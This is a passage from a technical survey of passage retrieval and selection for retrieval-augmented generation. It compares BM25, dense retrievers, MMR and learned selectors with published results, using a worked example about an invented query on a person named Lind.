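Random negatives are mostly about other subjects, so a model can reject them without learning to tell an answer from other passages on the same topic. Hard negatives are passages that resemble the query but don't answer it. For their hard negative, Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 result that did not contain the answer. For the Lind query, this would be P1, the members' page.

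With 127 in-batch negatives, at least one of the first five retrieved passages contained the answer for 55.8% of the development questions in Natural Questions. Adding one BM25 hard negative per question raised this to 65.8%. In a smaller batch, a second hard negative per question gave no further gain.

Later systems take hard negatives from stronger retrievers. In *Data Curation and Model Souping* (2026), training a small Qwen3 embedding model with 23 hard negatives per question raised nDCG@10 from 0.380 to 0.444 on a large set of web search questions. Recall@1000 stayed at 0.98, so the model found about as many relevant passages as before but ranked them better at the top of the list, which determines what a generator receives.

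Hard-negative mining can also pick passages that answer the question, because annotators seldom label every good passage in a collection. If the training data lists P2 as the answer for Lind's spouse and the mining software picks P3 as a negative, training pushes P3 away from a question it answers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, have a language model copy an answer from each mined passage, if there is one, and rank these answers together with the one from the labelled positive. If a mined passage's answer ranks above the labelled positive's, they add the passage as another positive. If its answer ranks lower, they drop the passage from the training data, and if it contains no answer, they keep it as a negative. On BEIR, a collection of varied search tests, relabelling and dropping together worked better than either alone.

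### The Lind query again

Suppose a dense retriever gives the six passages these similarities to the query. The numbers are invented:

| Passage | Similarity (invented) |
|---|---|
| P2 (married Reyes) | 0.74 |
| P3 (Reyes and Lind wed) | 0.72 |
| P6 (born in Tromsø) | 0.70 |
| P4 (Harbour Institute) | 0.63 |
| P1 (members' page) | 0.60 |
| P5 (Lynd, born in Oslo) | 0.55 |

The generator gets P2, P3 and P6. All three are gold passages, so Recall@3 is 0.75, up from 0.25 with BM25, and nDCG@3 is 1. The generator can now write "Lind was born in Tromsø and married the architect Tomas Reyes in 1994", which is accurate but omits her employer.

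The retriever returns P3 instead of P4 because it compares each passage only with the query, so P3 keeps its high score even though P2 already reports the marriage. Near-duplicates also have similar vectors, so if one ranks high, the others tend to as well.

### Dense Passage Retrieval against BM25

Karpukhin and colleagues' Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) made this design standard in question answering, and Lewis and colleagues used DPR in the first RAG system. DPR consists of two copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, each of which produces vectors of 768 numbers. Earlier dense retrievers relied on computationally intensive extra pretraining, whereas DPR needed only questions paired with passages. Training on 1,000 such pairs was enough for it to beat BM25 on Natural Questions.

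The table below gives top-20 accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages contains the answer. It also gives the share of final answers that exactly matched the reference. A BERT model trained separately for each retriever copied these answers from up to 100 retrieved passages.

| Dataset | Top-20, BM25 | Top-20, DPR | Answers, BM25 | Answers, DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
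| Natural Questions | 59.1% | 78.4% | 32.6% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9% | 79.4% | 52.4% | 56.8% |
| WebQuestions | 55.0% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9% | 79.8% | 24.9% | 25.9% |
| SQuAD | 68.8% | 63.2% | 38.1% | 29.8% |

DPR retrieved passages containing the answer more often on four of the five datasets, and the accuracy of the final answers improved on the same four, but by less. On Natural Questions, retrieval accuracy rose by 19 points and answer accuracy by 9. On CuratedTREC, retrieval accuracy rose by 9 points and answer accuracy by 1.

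BM25 still outperformed DPR on SQuAD. Annotators wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at the passage, so they reused its words. The passages also came from only about 500 Wikipedia articles, which gave DPR a narrow set of training examples. Natural Questions better reflects how people ask questions, because it uses real Google searches from people who had not seen the passage.

### Rare names

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, soon found a much larger weakness. They built a test called EntityQuestions from facts in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, by inserting names into 24 templates such as "Where was [name] born?" Average top-20 accuracy was 49.7% for DPR and 72.0% for BM25. DPR reached 25.4% on birthplaces, against 75.3% for BM25, and 35.6% on spouses, against 89.7%. Most of the Lind query consists of questions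 like these.

To find the cause, the researchers grouped the people and things in the questions by how many Wikipedia links point to them. DPR did well on those with the most links and much worse on rare ones, while rarity affected BM25 less. DPR also did better on names that appeared in its training questions.

They then trained DPR further on birthplace questions, with no names shared between training and test. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost level with BM25. Training only the passage encoder gave 72.8%, while training only the question encoder gave 45.4%, so most of the problem was in the passage vectors. Before this training, the vectors for passages that answer birthplace questions lay in one tight cluster. They captured that the passages were about somebody's birth but did not separate the people well enough. Training on birthplace questions also lowered accuracy on Natural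 Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, repeated the comparison with larger embedding models, on EntityQuestions and on a similar test called PopQA. They also trained an older and smaller model, Contriever, on synthetic questions about rare subjects. These are the shares of questions with an answer in the first ten passages:

| Retriever | PopQA, rare | PopQA, frequent | EntityQuestions, rare | EntityQuestions, frequent |
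|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 53.8% | 88.7% | 49.3% | 70.5% |
| Contriever, before extra training | 52.3% | 80.0% | 42.9% | 57.3% |
| Contriever, after extra training (RPDR) | 74.5% | 81.3% | 54.6% | 62.7% |

The larger models do far better than BM25 on well-known subjects. For rare subjects, they do worse than BM25 on PopQA and about as well on EntityQuestions. The trained Contriever beats all of them on rare subjects, so the weakness isn't inherent in dense vectors.

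The extra training used only questions that another model could reconstruct from their vectors, on the theory that such questions are easier to learn. Training on randomly chosen synthetic questions instead gave 66.8% accuracy on rare PopQA subjects, so about two thirds of the gain came from training on rare subjects rather than from selecting the questions this way. The trained model could distinguish John X from John XIX but still failed on unusual names such as "Ern Noskó". *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports similar blind spots for particular names in off-the-shelf retrievers and finds that simple classifiers can predict them, so a developer could look for them before users run into them.

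### Short passages, early mentions and literal matches

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested what else affects the score besides the answer. They took 250 questions for each test and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect:

- **Length.** Retrievers scored a sentence with the answer higher when it stood alone than when the rest of its article followed.
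- **Position.** The same sentence scored higher at the start of a document than further down.
- **Wording of names.** A document scored higher if it used the same form of a name as the question, for instance "US" and not "United States".
- **Repetition.** Extra sentences that mentioned the subject raised the score even when they did not help answer the question.

Dense retrievers probably prefer short documents because a single vector has to represent the whole text, so additional content dilutes the part relevant to the query.

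They then combined these biases in two documents for each question. One repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without giving the answer. The other contained the answer, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. When the question was who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeated the title and mentioned its mixed reviews, while the second put the sentence naming Ubisoft in the middle of text about a Nigerian town.

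Six small dense retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. The rate was 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger embedding model, and 7.6% for ColBERTv2, a late-interaction model. These figures are a poor guide to how often retrieval fails in ordinary use, because few real passages place an answer inside text about something else. But the models showed preferences in the same direction in the single-bias tests, which used more natural documents.

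Several of these biases favor P1. It begins with Lind's full name and repeats the query's words, so its invented similarity of 0.60 may be too low. A real dense retriever could rank P1 above P4, and perhaps above P6.

Splitting documents into short passages limits the harm that document length and the position of relevant text do to dense retrieval. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) compared retrievers on texts of different lengths. Every dense model beat BM25 on short texts but lost to it on both sets of long documents. On one of those sets, BM25 scored 0.822 and the best dense model scored 0.706.

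### What the number of dimensions allows

A query vector is a single point, and the system returns the passages nearest to it. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many different sets of passages such a system can return. Suppose that for every possible set of k passages from a collection of n, some query must score all k at least 2γ higher than every other passage. The quantity γ is called the margin. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy:

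$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

In the proof, each set needs its own query vector, and any two of these vectors must be at least 2γ apart for each to rank its own set first. Only a limited number of vectors with that spacing fit on a sphere in d dimensions.

The formula requires only two dimensions for the twenty possible sets of three Lind passages and a margin of 0.1. For a million passages, it requires 52 dimensions for sets of ten, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale systems often use fewer than 1,000.

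*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites an older theorem showing that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of k passages, if any positive margin is acceptable. Five dimensions could therefore be enough to retrieve every pair of passages from a collection of any size. But for a thousand passages, the construction guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which a tiny change in a vector could erase.

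Their own theorem is more encouraging, because it shows that embeddings can reach nearly the best possible margin with a number of dimensions proportional to k log n. Growing a collection from a million to a billion passages therefore raises the number of dimensions needed by only about half. They also show that the best possible margin for all sets of k passages is about 1/(2√k), regardless of the number of dimensions. For sets of 100, this is 0.05, so Weller and colleagues' figure of 425 assumes a margin that no embedding could reach. With a margin of 0.05, their formula gives 335.

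Weller and colleagues also built a practical test, LIMIT, from 50,000 invented profiles that list what people like. Each of the 1,000 queries has the form "Who likes X?" and two profiles that answer it correctly. These pairs cover nearly every possible pairing of the same 46 profiles. The best embedding models of 2025 struggled to reach 20% Recall@100, while BM25 was almost perfect. When the collection contained only the 46 relevant profiles, no embedding model reached 60% Recall@2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, made no mistakes when given all 46 profiles and all the queries at once.

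BM25's success depended on exact wording. When the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89% and a Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 39%.

A shortage of dimensions can't fully explain these results. When Weller and colleagues ignored language and optimised the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 profiles, yet the models that failed had up to 4,096. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined whether the problem lay in the query vectors. They left the passage vectors unchanged and used the known right answers to compute the best query vector for each question. These query vectors achieved at least 95% recall on nearly all of the 20 datasets tested, while actual query encoders rarely exceeded 50%.

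After training on 700 of the LIMIT queries, Qwen3-Embedding-4B (2,560 dimensions) had learned those perfectly but reached only 6.8% recall on the other 300, although the right answers came from the same 46 profiles. A late-interaction model with the same kind of training reached 99.8%, probably because it can match the word for the liked item directly.

This is good evidence that, on these datasets, the query encoder performs far below what the embedding space allows. But the 95% ceiling is a generous estimate of what an encoder could achieve. With thousands of dimensions and only a handful of right answers, some query vector will separate almost any set of answers from the rest, but a network may not be able to find that vector from the query's words. Wikum and colleagues add that different training might produce better encoders.

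The number of embedding dimensions still matters in some systems. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to too few dimensions, in tests of embeddings with at most 384. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) finds that retrieval performance follows a power law in the number of dimensions.

Late interaction also has a theoretical advantage. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs retrieval tasks for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while sets of vectors can stay a manageable size. On a benchmark based on these tasks, training improved single-vector models only slightly but improved late-interaction models substantially. *NeoMME* points out that such constructions do not establish that late interaction is better on every task.

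The Lind query is difficult because its single vector has to lie near three passages, one about a birth, one about a marriage and one about a job. An agent can avoid the problem by sending a separate query for each fact.

### Near-copies with a different fact

Many current embedding models begin as large language models, which store much factual knowledge. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested whether embedding models can still use that knowledge. They used a benchmark by Muhlgay and colleagues that pairs each true sentence with three slightly altered false versions. For example, one false version changes the name of a bill from "Telegraph Bill" to "Wireless Bill".

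The original language models chose the version to which they assigned the highest probability and were typically right 60% to 70% of the time. The embedding models made from them chose the version closest to the opening text and were typically right 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points, with a median drop of 28. Rerankers were also less accurate than the language models they were made from.

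Wu and colleagues then added 996 sentences from other questions to the best embedding model's four options, and its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. That is a small fall for a pool 250 times as large, although they see it as sensitivity to the number of distractors. The three near-copies among the original options had already caused most of the errors, so the model is much better at finding the right topic than at choosing between versions of a fact.

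In a further test, GPT-4.1 reworded the true sentences to resemble the opening text as little as possible while keeping their meaning. On questions that an embedding model and a reranker had previously answered correctly, accuracy fell to around 30%. Much of their earlier success had therefore come from similar wording.

The comparison with language models is not quite fair. A language model is trained to predict the next words of a text, and its training data may have included the true sentences. An embedding model is trained to place related texts close together, and a false sentence about the Telegraph Act is as closely related to the subject as a true one. The experiment therefore can't show how much knowledge the training erased and how much remains in the network without affecting the similarity score.

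The effect on retrieval is the same in either case. If one page gives Lind's birthplace as Tromsø and another wrongly gives it as Oslo, their vectors will be close together, and small differences in wording may decide which ranks higher. The generator may then receive the false page, which would affect its text as other near-miss passages do.

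## Choosing passages one after another, or as a set

The dense retriever scored each passage separately, so it returned two passages about Lind's marriage and none about her employer. A more accurate relevance score would not have prevented this, since both passages are relevant.

Sequential selection, also called autoregressive selection, makes each choice depend on the earlier ones. It treats the whole list as one event and breaks its probability into steps:

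$$P(p_1, \dots, p_k \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(p_i \mid q, p_1, \dots, p_{i-1})$$

This equation is a rule of probability and holds for any way of choosing passages. Ordinary top-k ranking simplifies it by replacing every factor with P(pᵢ | q), so earlier choices have no effect. In the full equation, P3 can have a high probability as the first choice but a low one after P2 is chosen, while P4's probability rises.

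Choosing passages one at a time also saves computation. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten passages from a pool of 100, but this method computes at most 955 scores. However, it isn't guaranteed to find the best set.

### Maximal marginal relevance

The simplest rule of this kind needs no training. Carbonell and Goldstein proposed maximal marginal relevance (MMR) in 1998. At each step it picks the passage with the highest value of:

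$$\lambda \,\text{sim}(q, p) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(p, s)$$

S is the set of passages chosen so far, and λ sets the weight of relevance relative to novelty. This example applies the rule to the Lind query with λ = 0.7. The query similarities come from the dense retriever, and the similarities between passages are invented. P2 is the most similar to the query, so it is chosen first.

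| Passage | Similarity to query | Similarity to P2 | Similarity to P6 | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P6 (born in Tromsø) | 0.70 | 0.60 | – | **0.31** | – |
| P4 (Harbour Institute) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | **0.29** |
| P1 (members' page) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| P5 (Lynd, born in Oslo) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| P3 (Reyes and Lind wed) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

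P4 replaces P3, and the generator receives all three facts.

When λ is above 0.83, P3 returns to the selection. When λ is 0.3, MMR chooses P5 second because it is the passage least like P2. P6 then scores badly because it resembles P5, so the generator gets Oslo as a birthplace but not Tromsø. MMR treats similar passages as repeats, even when they give different birthplaces.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Passage Ranking for Diverse Multi-Answer Retrieval*, tried MMR on questions with several correct answers. MMR made the passages more varied but so much less relevant that the overall results got worse. They attribute this to MMR-like methods being better suited to broad topics, for which dozens of documents may be relevant, than to specific questions.

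### A network that outputs passage numbers

Min and colleagues therefore trained a network to make the choices. Brahman, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Grounded Keys-to-Text Generation*, used nearly the same design to pick sources for descriptions of people, places and events. Both adapted Fusion-in-Decoder, a network built to answer questions from many passages at once. It works like this:

1. Software joins the query, a passage number and the passage text into one input for each candidate.
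2. An encoder processes each of these inputs separately and produces a vector for every token. The query and the passage go through the encoder together, as in a cross-encoder.
3. The system puts the vectors of all the candidates into one long sequence.
4. A decoder, which has access to the whole sequence, gives every passage number a probability. The system takes the most probable one, say 2.
5. The decoder receives the 2 as its own previous output and computes new probabilities. It has access to the vectors of both P2 and P3, so it can learn to give 3 a low probability now.
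6. The last step repeats until there are k numbers.

Whether the network learns to avoid repeats depends on its training data. Brahman and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce a ranking of 40 candidate passages, ordered by the share of a reference text's two-word sequences that each contained. This ranking scores each passage separately, so two passages with the same sentence rank next to each other, and the network is very unlikely to have learned from it to skip duplicates. Their ranker still led to more accurate descriptions than a dense ranker did.

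Min and colleagues built their training data around coverage. For each question, they collected a small set of passages that together contain as many of the correct answers as possible. At each step, the network had to give a high probability to any passage in this set that was not yet on the list:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \; \sum_{o \,\in\, O \setminus S_{t-1}} -\log P(o \mid q, S_{t-1})$$

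O is the set of useful passages and S is the list of passages chosen so far. No particular order is right, so for the Lind query the network could begin with P2, P4 or P6.

### When an early choice is wrong

Networks that output sequences are usually trained by teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct earlier choices at every step. In use, it receives its own earlier choices. If it picks P1 first, it must continue from a list unlike any in its training, and it cannot remove P1.

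Min and colleagues prepared their network for this by mixing wrong passages into the lists it trained on. After P1, the network still had to find P2, P4 and P6. On WebQSP, a set of questions that often have many answers, the network trained with teacher forcing found every answer to 51.2% of the multi-answer questions, and training on the mixed lists raised this to 56.7%. Beam search, which keeps several partial lists and picks the most probable at the end, made almost no difference. P1 still takes up a place even after this training, so a list of three that includes it can hold only two of the facts about Lind.

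When k is larger than the number of answers, the network keeps scoring passages for new answers even after it has covered them all. Min and colleagues therefore let the system either move on to the next step or take another passage from a step it had already reached. Taking every passage from one step would be the same as scoring passages separately. On AmbigQA, whose questions have 2.2 answers on average, the system took its ten passages from an average of 2.9 steps, and the share of questions with all answers found rose from 65.0% to 67.1%.

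To measure the effect of the conditioning, they trained a second ranker with the same network but only one step, and took its ten most probable passages. These are the results for questions with more than one answer. F1 measures the overlap between the generated answers and the correct ones.

| Dataset | All answers found, separate scoring | All answers found, joint selection | Answer F1, separate scoring | Answer F1, joint selection |
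|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 43.1% | 48.9% | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| AmbigQA | 46.2% | 48.2% | 36.2 | 37.6 |
| TREC | 42.2% | 43.3% | 31.8 | 33.3 |

The measure is strict because a question with up to ten answers counts only if the ten passages contain all of them. The gains are small but come from a clean comparison. For the question of who plays Mark on the TV show *Roseanne*, the separate ranker's first four passages covered only the actor Glenn Quinn. The joint ranker's first three passages were also about Quinn, but its fourth named Ames McNamara, who was cast in a similar role decades later. The generator tended to list too few answers, so it probably did not benefit fully from the better passages.

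### Stopping early and following links

A decoder can also output a stop signal, which lets the number of passages vary with the query. *GERE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to check claims against Wikipedia. One decoder writes the titles of relevant articles and can only produce titles that exist. A second decoder then picks evidence sentences from those articles, taking into account the sentences it has already picked. If the first decoder misses an article, the second can't pick sentences from it.

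GERE picked 2.4 sentences per claim on average, while most competing systems used five. One of these, KGAT, found 87.5% of the needed sentences, but only 25.2% of the sentences it returned were needed. GERE found 77.2% of the needed sentences, and 54.3% of those it returned were needed. Five existing claim checkers were each 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate with GERE's sentences than with their original evidence. Chen and colleagues found that the original evidence often contained conflicting sentences.

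They attribute the improvement to the dependence between choices, but the shorter lists may explain most of it. An earlier system that trimmed its list in a separate step had nearly the same precision (52.2%) and recall (77.9%).

Conditioning on earlier passages also helps when one passage contains the name needed to find the next. Aly and Vlachos (2022), in *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification*, give the example of a false claim that an Iraqi comedian born in 1973 hosted the 66th Primetime Emmy Awards. The article on the ceremony names Seth Meyers as host, and the article on Meyers describes him as American. The claim never mentions Meyers, and a search using its words would lead to articles about Iraqi comedians. MMR would not help find the article on Meyers, because it uses the last passage only to make the next one different.

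The AdMIRaL system retrieves articles, keeps the five best sentences and generates the title of another article from the claim and those sentences. After each round, another network matches each part of the claim to a piece of evidence. If any part has no related evidence, the system runs another round.

This method raised document recall by 1.4% and F1 by 4.6% over the best earlier results on FEVER, the main test of claim checking. It was competitive with the best systems on two harder tests. It also needs no stored passage vectors, and its files for the largest collection took up 20.7 GB, compared with 124.2 GB for a late-interaction retriever. Agents that search repeatedly can also follow such links.

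### Selectors trained on annotated evidence

Newer selectors use a language model to pick from a numbered list of candidates, and they differ mainly in their training data. Meng, Liu and colleagues (*From Ranking to Selection*, 2025) trained the Dynamic Passage Selector on about 215,000 questions, each paired with the passages needed to answer it. Most came from existing datasets, and GPT-4o wrote 5,000 further questions that each require several passages. The selector, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, receives the query and 30 passages, outputs the numbers of those to keep, and stops when it has selected enough.

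Meng and colleagues compared it with seven ready-made rerankers, most of which did best when they passed on five passages. The generator was the same for all. These are the F1 scores of the final answers:

| Dataset | Best of the seven rerankers | Dynamic Passage Selector |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.1 | 66.3 |
| MuSiQue | 25.0 | 28.9 |
| 2WikiMQA | 36.4 | 46.1 |
| Legal | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| Computer science | 19.9 | 29.4 |

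Questions in the top three datasets usually require facts from several passages. The selector's training data included the training questions of HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which explains much of its lead there. Training without those questions lowered its F1 on HotpotQA to 47.0, below all seven rerankers. Its F1 fell almost as far on 2WikiMQA, which was not in the training data, so what the selector learned from those questions carries over to similar ones. Leaving them out made little difference on the legal and computer science questions.

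Training the selector required four graphics processors. Running it takes more computation than running a reranker that scores passages separately, and if the pool of passages is too large for its input, the passages must be processed in overlapping portions.

*CURATOR*, by Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah (2026), selects short spans, such as a sentence or a table cell, instead of whole passages. It builds on a model from the company Perplexity that makes many yes-or-no decisions about one input at once. Before further training, this model became worse at telling evidence from other text as the number of spans grew. Dasgupta and colleagues trained it on sets of 8 to 128 spans from three datasets with annotated evidence, and the decline disappeared.

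The test used QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers, and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of evidence. The table gives the share of annotated evidence that each method kept and the time it took per question.

| Method | Evidence kept | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 reranker, each span separately | 33.2% | 0.69 |
| BGE reranker, each span separately | 37.6% | 0.30 |
| Perplexity model, all spans in one run | 42.8% | 0.91 |
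| Perplexity model, one run per span with all the others visible | 48.4% | 20.07 |
| CURATOR, all spans in one run | 54.7% | 0.93 |

Scoring a span alongside the others helps because a sentence about the Thames looks irrelevant to a question about the 2012 Olympics until another sentence places the Games in London. But CURATOR's last step just sorts the spans by score and adds them until the space is full. Its training labels mark whether a span is evidence, not whether it adds anything to the others, so P2 and P3 could both score high.

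### Selectors trained on the generator's answers

Annotated evidence is expensive, and it may not match what helps a particular generator. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OptiSet*, instead measure how much a set of passages S raises the generator's probability of writing the correct answer:

$$\Delta H = H_S - H_0, \qquad H_S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{1}{P(a_i \mid a_{<i}, q, S)}$$

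The correct answer has n tokens, and the generator predicts each token aᵢ from the query, the passages and the answer's earlier tokens. H₀ is the same average computed without passages. Suppose the answer is a single token to which the generator gives a probability of 0.2 without passages. A set of passages that raises this to 0.6 has a ΔH of 0.51 − 1.61 = −1.10 and counts as good, while one that lowers it to 0.1 has a ΔH of +0.69 and counts as harmful.

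To get passage sets worth comparing, Jiang and colleagues had a language model split each training question into sub-questions, select passages for each, pool those passages and select again from the pool. They repeated this ten times per question, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to output the best set and rank the others in the right order.

OptiSet, which chose between 2.3 and 2.7 passages on average, was compared with retrievers and rerankers that passed on three. Its answer F1 was 43.3 on HotpotQA, against 42.2 for the best competitor, and 75.8 against 74.6 on TriviaQA. On MuSiQue it was slightly behind, at 15.5 against 15.8. Its largest lead was on Bamboogle, at 32.7 against 30.6, but that dataset has only 125 questions, and OptiSet led by a single question when outputs were scored on whether they contained the correct answer. The method needs only two graphics processors for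 training and gives the generator less text to process, but a language model still has to read all 20 candidate passages for every query.

*CAR* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses feedback from the generator but judges each passage separately. It samples several answers with the passage and several without it, then ranks the passage higher if including it makes the answers agree more with each other. This raised answer F1 on Natural Questions by only 0.43 points. Agreement is also an imperfect sign of accuracy, since P5 could make a generator answer "Oslo" every time.

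Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, reward a selector for something that at first seems perverse. The generator answers the question ten times from each set of five passages, and the reward depends on the share of correct answers, p̂:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\hat{p}}{c}, \; \frac{1 - \hat{p}}{1 - c}\right), \qquad c = 0.5$$

A set of passages gets the full reward of 1 if it leads to five correct answers out of ten, 0.4 if it leads to eight, and 0 if it leads to ten. Smaller terms reward relevance and penalise sets of the wrong size.

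The reward makes sense because this selector only produces training material for the generator, which learns nothing from questions it always gets right or cannot answer. In an example about a retired Argentine forward who played for the football club Valencia, the selector keeps the two passages that identify Claudio López through three rounds of training. But it moves them further down and surrounds them with passages about Mario Kempes, another Argentine forward who played for the club. After training, Sun and colleagues discard the selector, and the generator uses the top five passages from an ordinary retriever.

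A 7-billion-parameter generator trained on selected passages answered 39.1% of questions exactly correctly, averaged over seven datasets. The same model scored 26.9% without training, 28.0% with a reranker added, and 31.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on retrieved passages. Most of the improvement comes from training the generator, not from the selector. When Sun and colleagues trained the generator on ordinary retrieved passages instead of selected ones, the average on three datasets fell only from 44.2% to 42.2%, and the result on HotpotQA was better without the selector (41.9% against 38.8%). Training takes a lot of computation, with up to 80 generated answers per question in each round of selector training, but answering a query takes no more than before.

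### Fewer passages or complementary ones

A selector can help by dropping passages that would distract the generator, or by using the space for facts that the other passages lack. Most of the comparisons above don't separate these two effects, because the selectors also gave the generator fewer passages than the methods they were compared with.

Shorter lists help some generators. Meng and colleagues gave their generator two to eight passages from an ordinary ranking. Recall kept rising as passages were added, but answer F1 fell after five passages on HotpotQA and after three on MuSiQue. They did not compare their selector with a reranker using the same number of passages for each question, so their results cannot show how much of the selector's lead comes from stopping early.

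In two other experiments, shortening the list of passages changed the results little. Jiang and colleagues' first selection step kept 3.8 passages on average. Adding a second step reduced this to 2.0, and the average answer score rose only from 25.4 to 25.6. Sun and colleagues removed every passage that their trained generator had not cited, and accuracy stayed within half a point on all three datasets. Removing the cited passages instead lowered accuracy by more than 24 points. Their generator had learned to cope with irrelevant passages, which may be why removing them did not help.

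The best evidence for choosing complementary passages is Min and colleagues' comparison, in which both rankers supplied ten passages. Jiang and colleagues' results also support choosing them. Adding the sub-questions raised the score from 25.6 to 26.3 with almost no change in the number of passages. A selector that only imitated the best sets kept an average of 1.9 passages and scored 22.8, while one that also learned to rank sets kept 2.4 and scored 27.8. That difference in scores is too large to attribute to an extra half a passage.

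OptiSet's sets also contained less repetition than those of RankZephyr, a well-known reranker, but the difference shrank when both supplied three passages. Even where OptiSet improved the final answers, its passages were seldom more likely than the rerankers' to contain the answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its passages work better together, though having fewer of them may also have helped.

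Dasgupta and colleagues gave every method the same number of tokens, which rules out shorter input as an explanation. A generator with 120 billion parameters answered questions from MuSiQue, and these are the shares it got right:

| Selection method | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 reranker, whole passages | 19.3% | 47.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 reranker, short spans | 39.7% | 52.4% | 56.5% |
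| Perplexity model before training, short spans | 40.3% | 47.1% | 56.6% |
| CURATOR, short spans | 48.7% | 55.7% | 56.8% |

With 128 tokens, switching the reranker from passages to spans doubled its score, because the spans left out the irrelevant sentences around the evidence. CURATOR's choice of spans added another nine points. The untrained model also considered the spans jointly but scored about the same as the reranker, so considering them jointly was not enough to produce this gain. With 2,048 tokens, the four methods scored within 0.3 points of each other. On a set of financial reports, also with 2,048 tokens, the three methods using spans scored 53.5% to 55.2%, while the reranker with whole passages scored 37.5%.

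## Oracle selection: what perfect passages would achieve

Oracle selection chooses passages using knowledge of the right answer. A working system can't do this because it doesn't have the answer, but researchers use oracle selection to estimate how much better selection could improve accuracy, which comparing two existing selectors doesn't show. If a generator is much more accurate with the oracle's passages than with the ones the system found, better selection is worth pursuing. If it isn't, the errors come from somewhere else.

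### Three kinds of oracle

An overlap oracle ranks passages by the words they share with a reference text, usually one written by a person. Its usual measure is ROUGE-2 recall, from a family of measures that Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced for grading automatic summaries against human ones. Applied to passages, it is:

$$\text{ROUGE-2 recall} = \frac{\text{word pairs in the reference that also occur in the passage}}{\text{all word pairs in the reference}}$$

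A word pair is two adjacent words. Suppose the reference for the Lind query is "Lind was born in Tromsø, married the architect Tomas Reyes in 1994 and joined the Harbour Institute as a chemist." This sentence has 20 words and therefore 19 pairs.

| Passage | Pairs shared with the reference | ROUGE-2 recall |
|---|---|---|
| P2 (married Reyes) | 6, from "married the" to "in 1994" | 0.32 |
| P4 (Harbour Institute) | 6, from "joined the" to "a chemist" | 0.32 |
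| P6 (born in Tromsø) | 4, from "Lind was" to "in Tromsø" | 0.21 |
| P3 (Reyes and Lind wed) | 2, "Tomas Reyes" and "in 1994" | 0.11 |
| P5 (Lynd, born in Oslo) | 2, "was born" and "born in" | 0.11 |
| P1 (members' page) | 0 | 0 |

The oracle selects P2, P4 and P6, which together supply all three facts. P4, which BM25 could not find, ties for first because the reference repeats its wording. But P5 scores as high as P3, although it is about someone else. Shared word pairs don't guarantee shared meaning, as Lin shows with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score because each shares one pair with the reference, "the gunman".

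An overlap oracle needs only a reference text, so it is easy to run on thousands of examples. Brahman and colleagues used one to train their ranker and as the benchmark when comparing four ways of choosing passages.

A gold-passage oracle supplies the passages that annotators marked as evidence. This avoids the dependence on wording, but the annotations do not show which passages repeat each other, so the oracle could still pick both P2 and P3.

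A generator-specific oracle supplies the passages with which one particular generator does best. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the usefulness of a passage p as:

$$u(p) = \text{accuracy with } p - \text{accuracy without any passage}$$

A passage is useful if u(p) is above zero, which for a single question means that the generator answers wrongly alone and correctly with p. They tested every passage in a pool made up of the top 20 search results and the annotated gold passages, then gave each model all the passages that were useful to it. These are the shares of questions answered correctly on Natural Questions and on factual questions from MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches:

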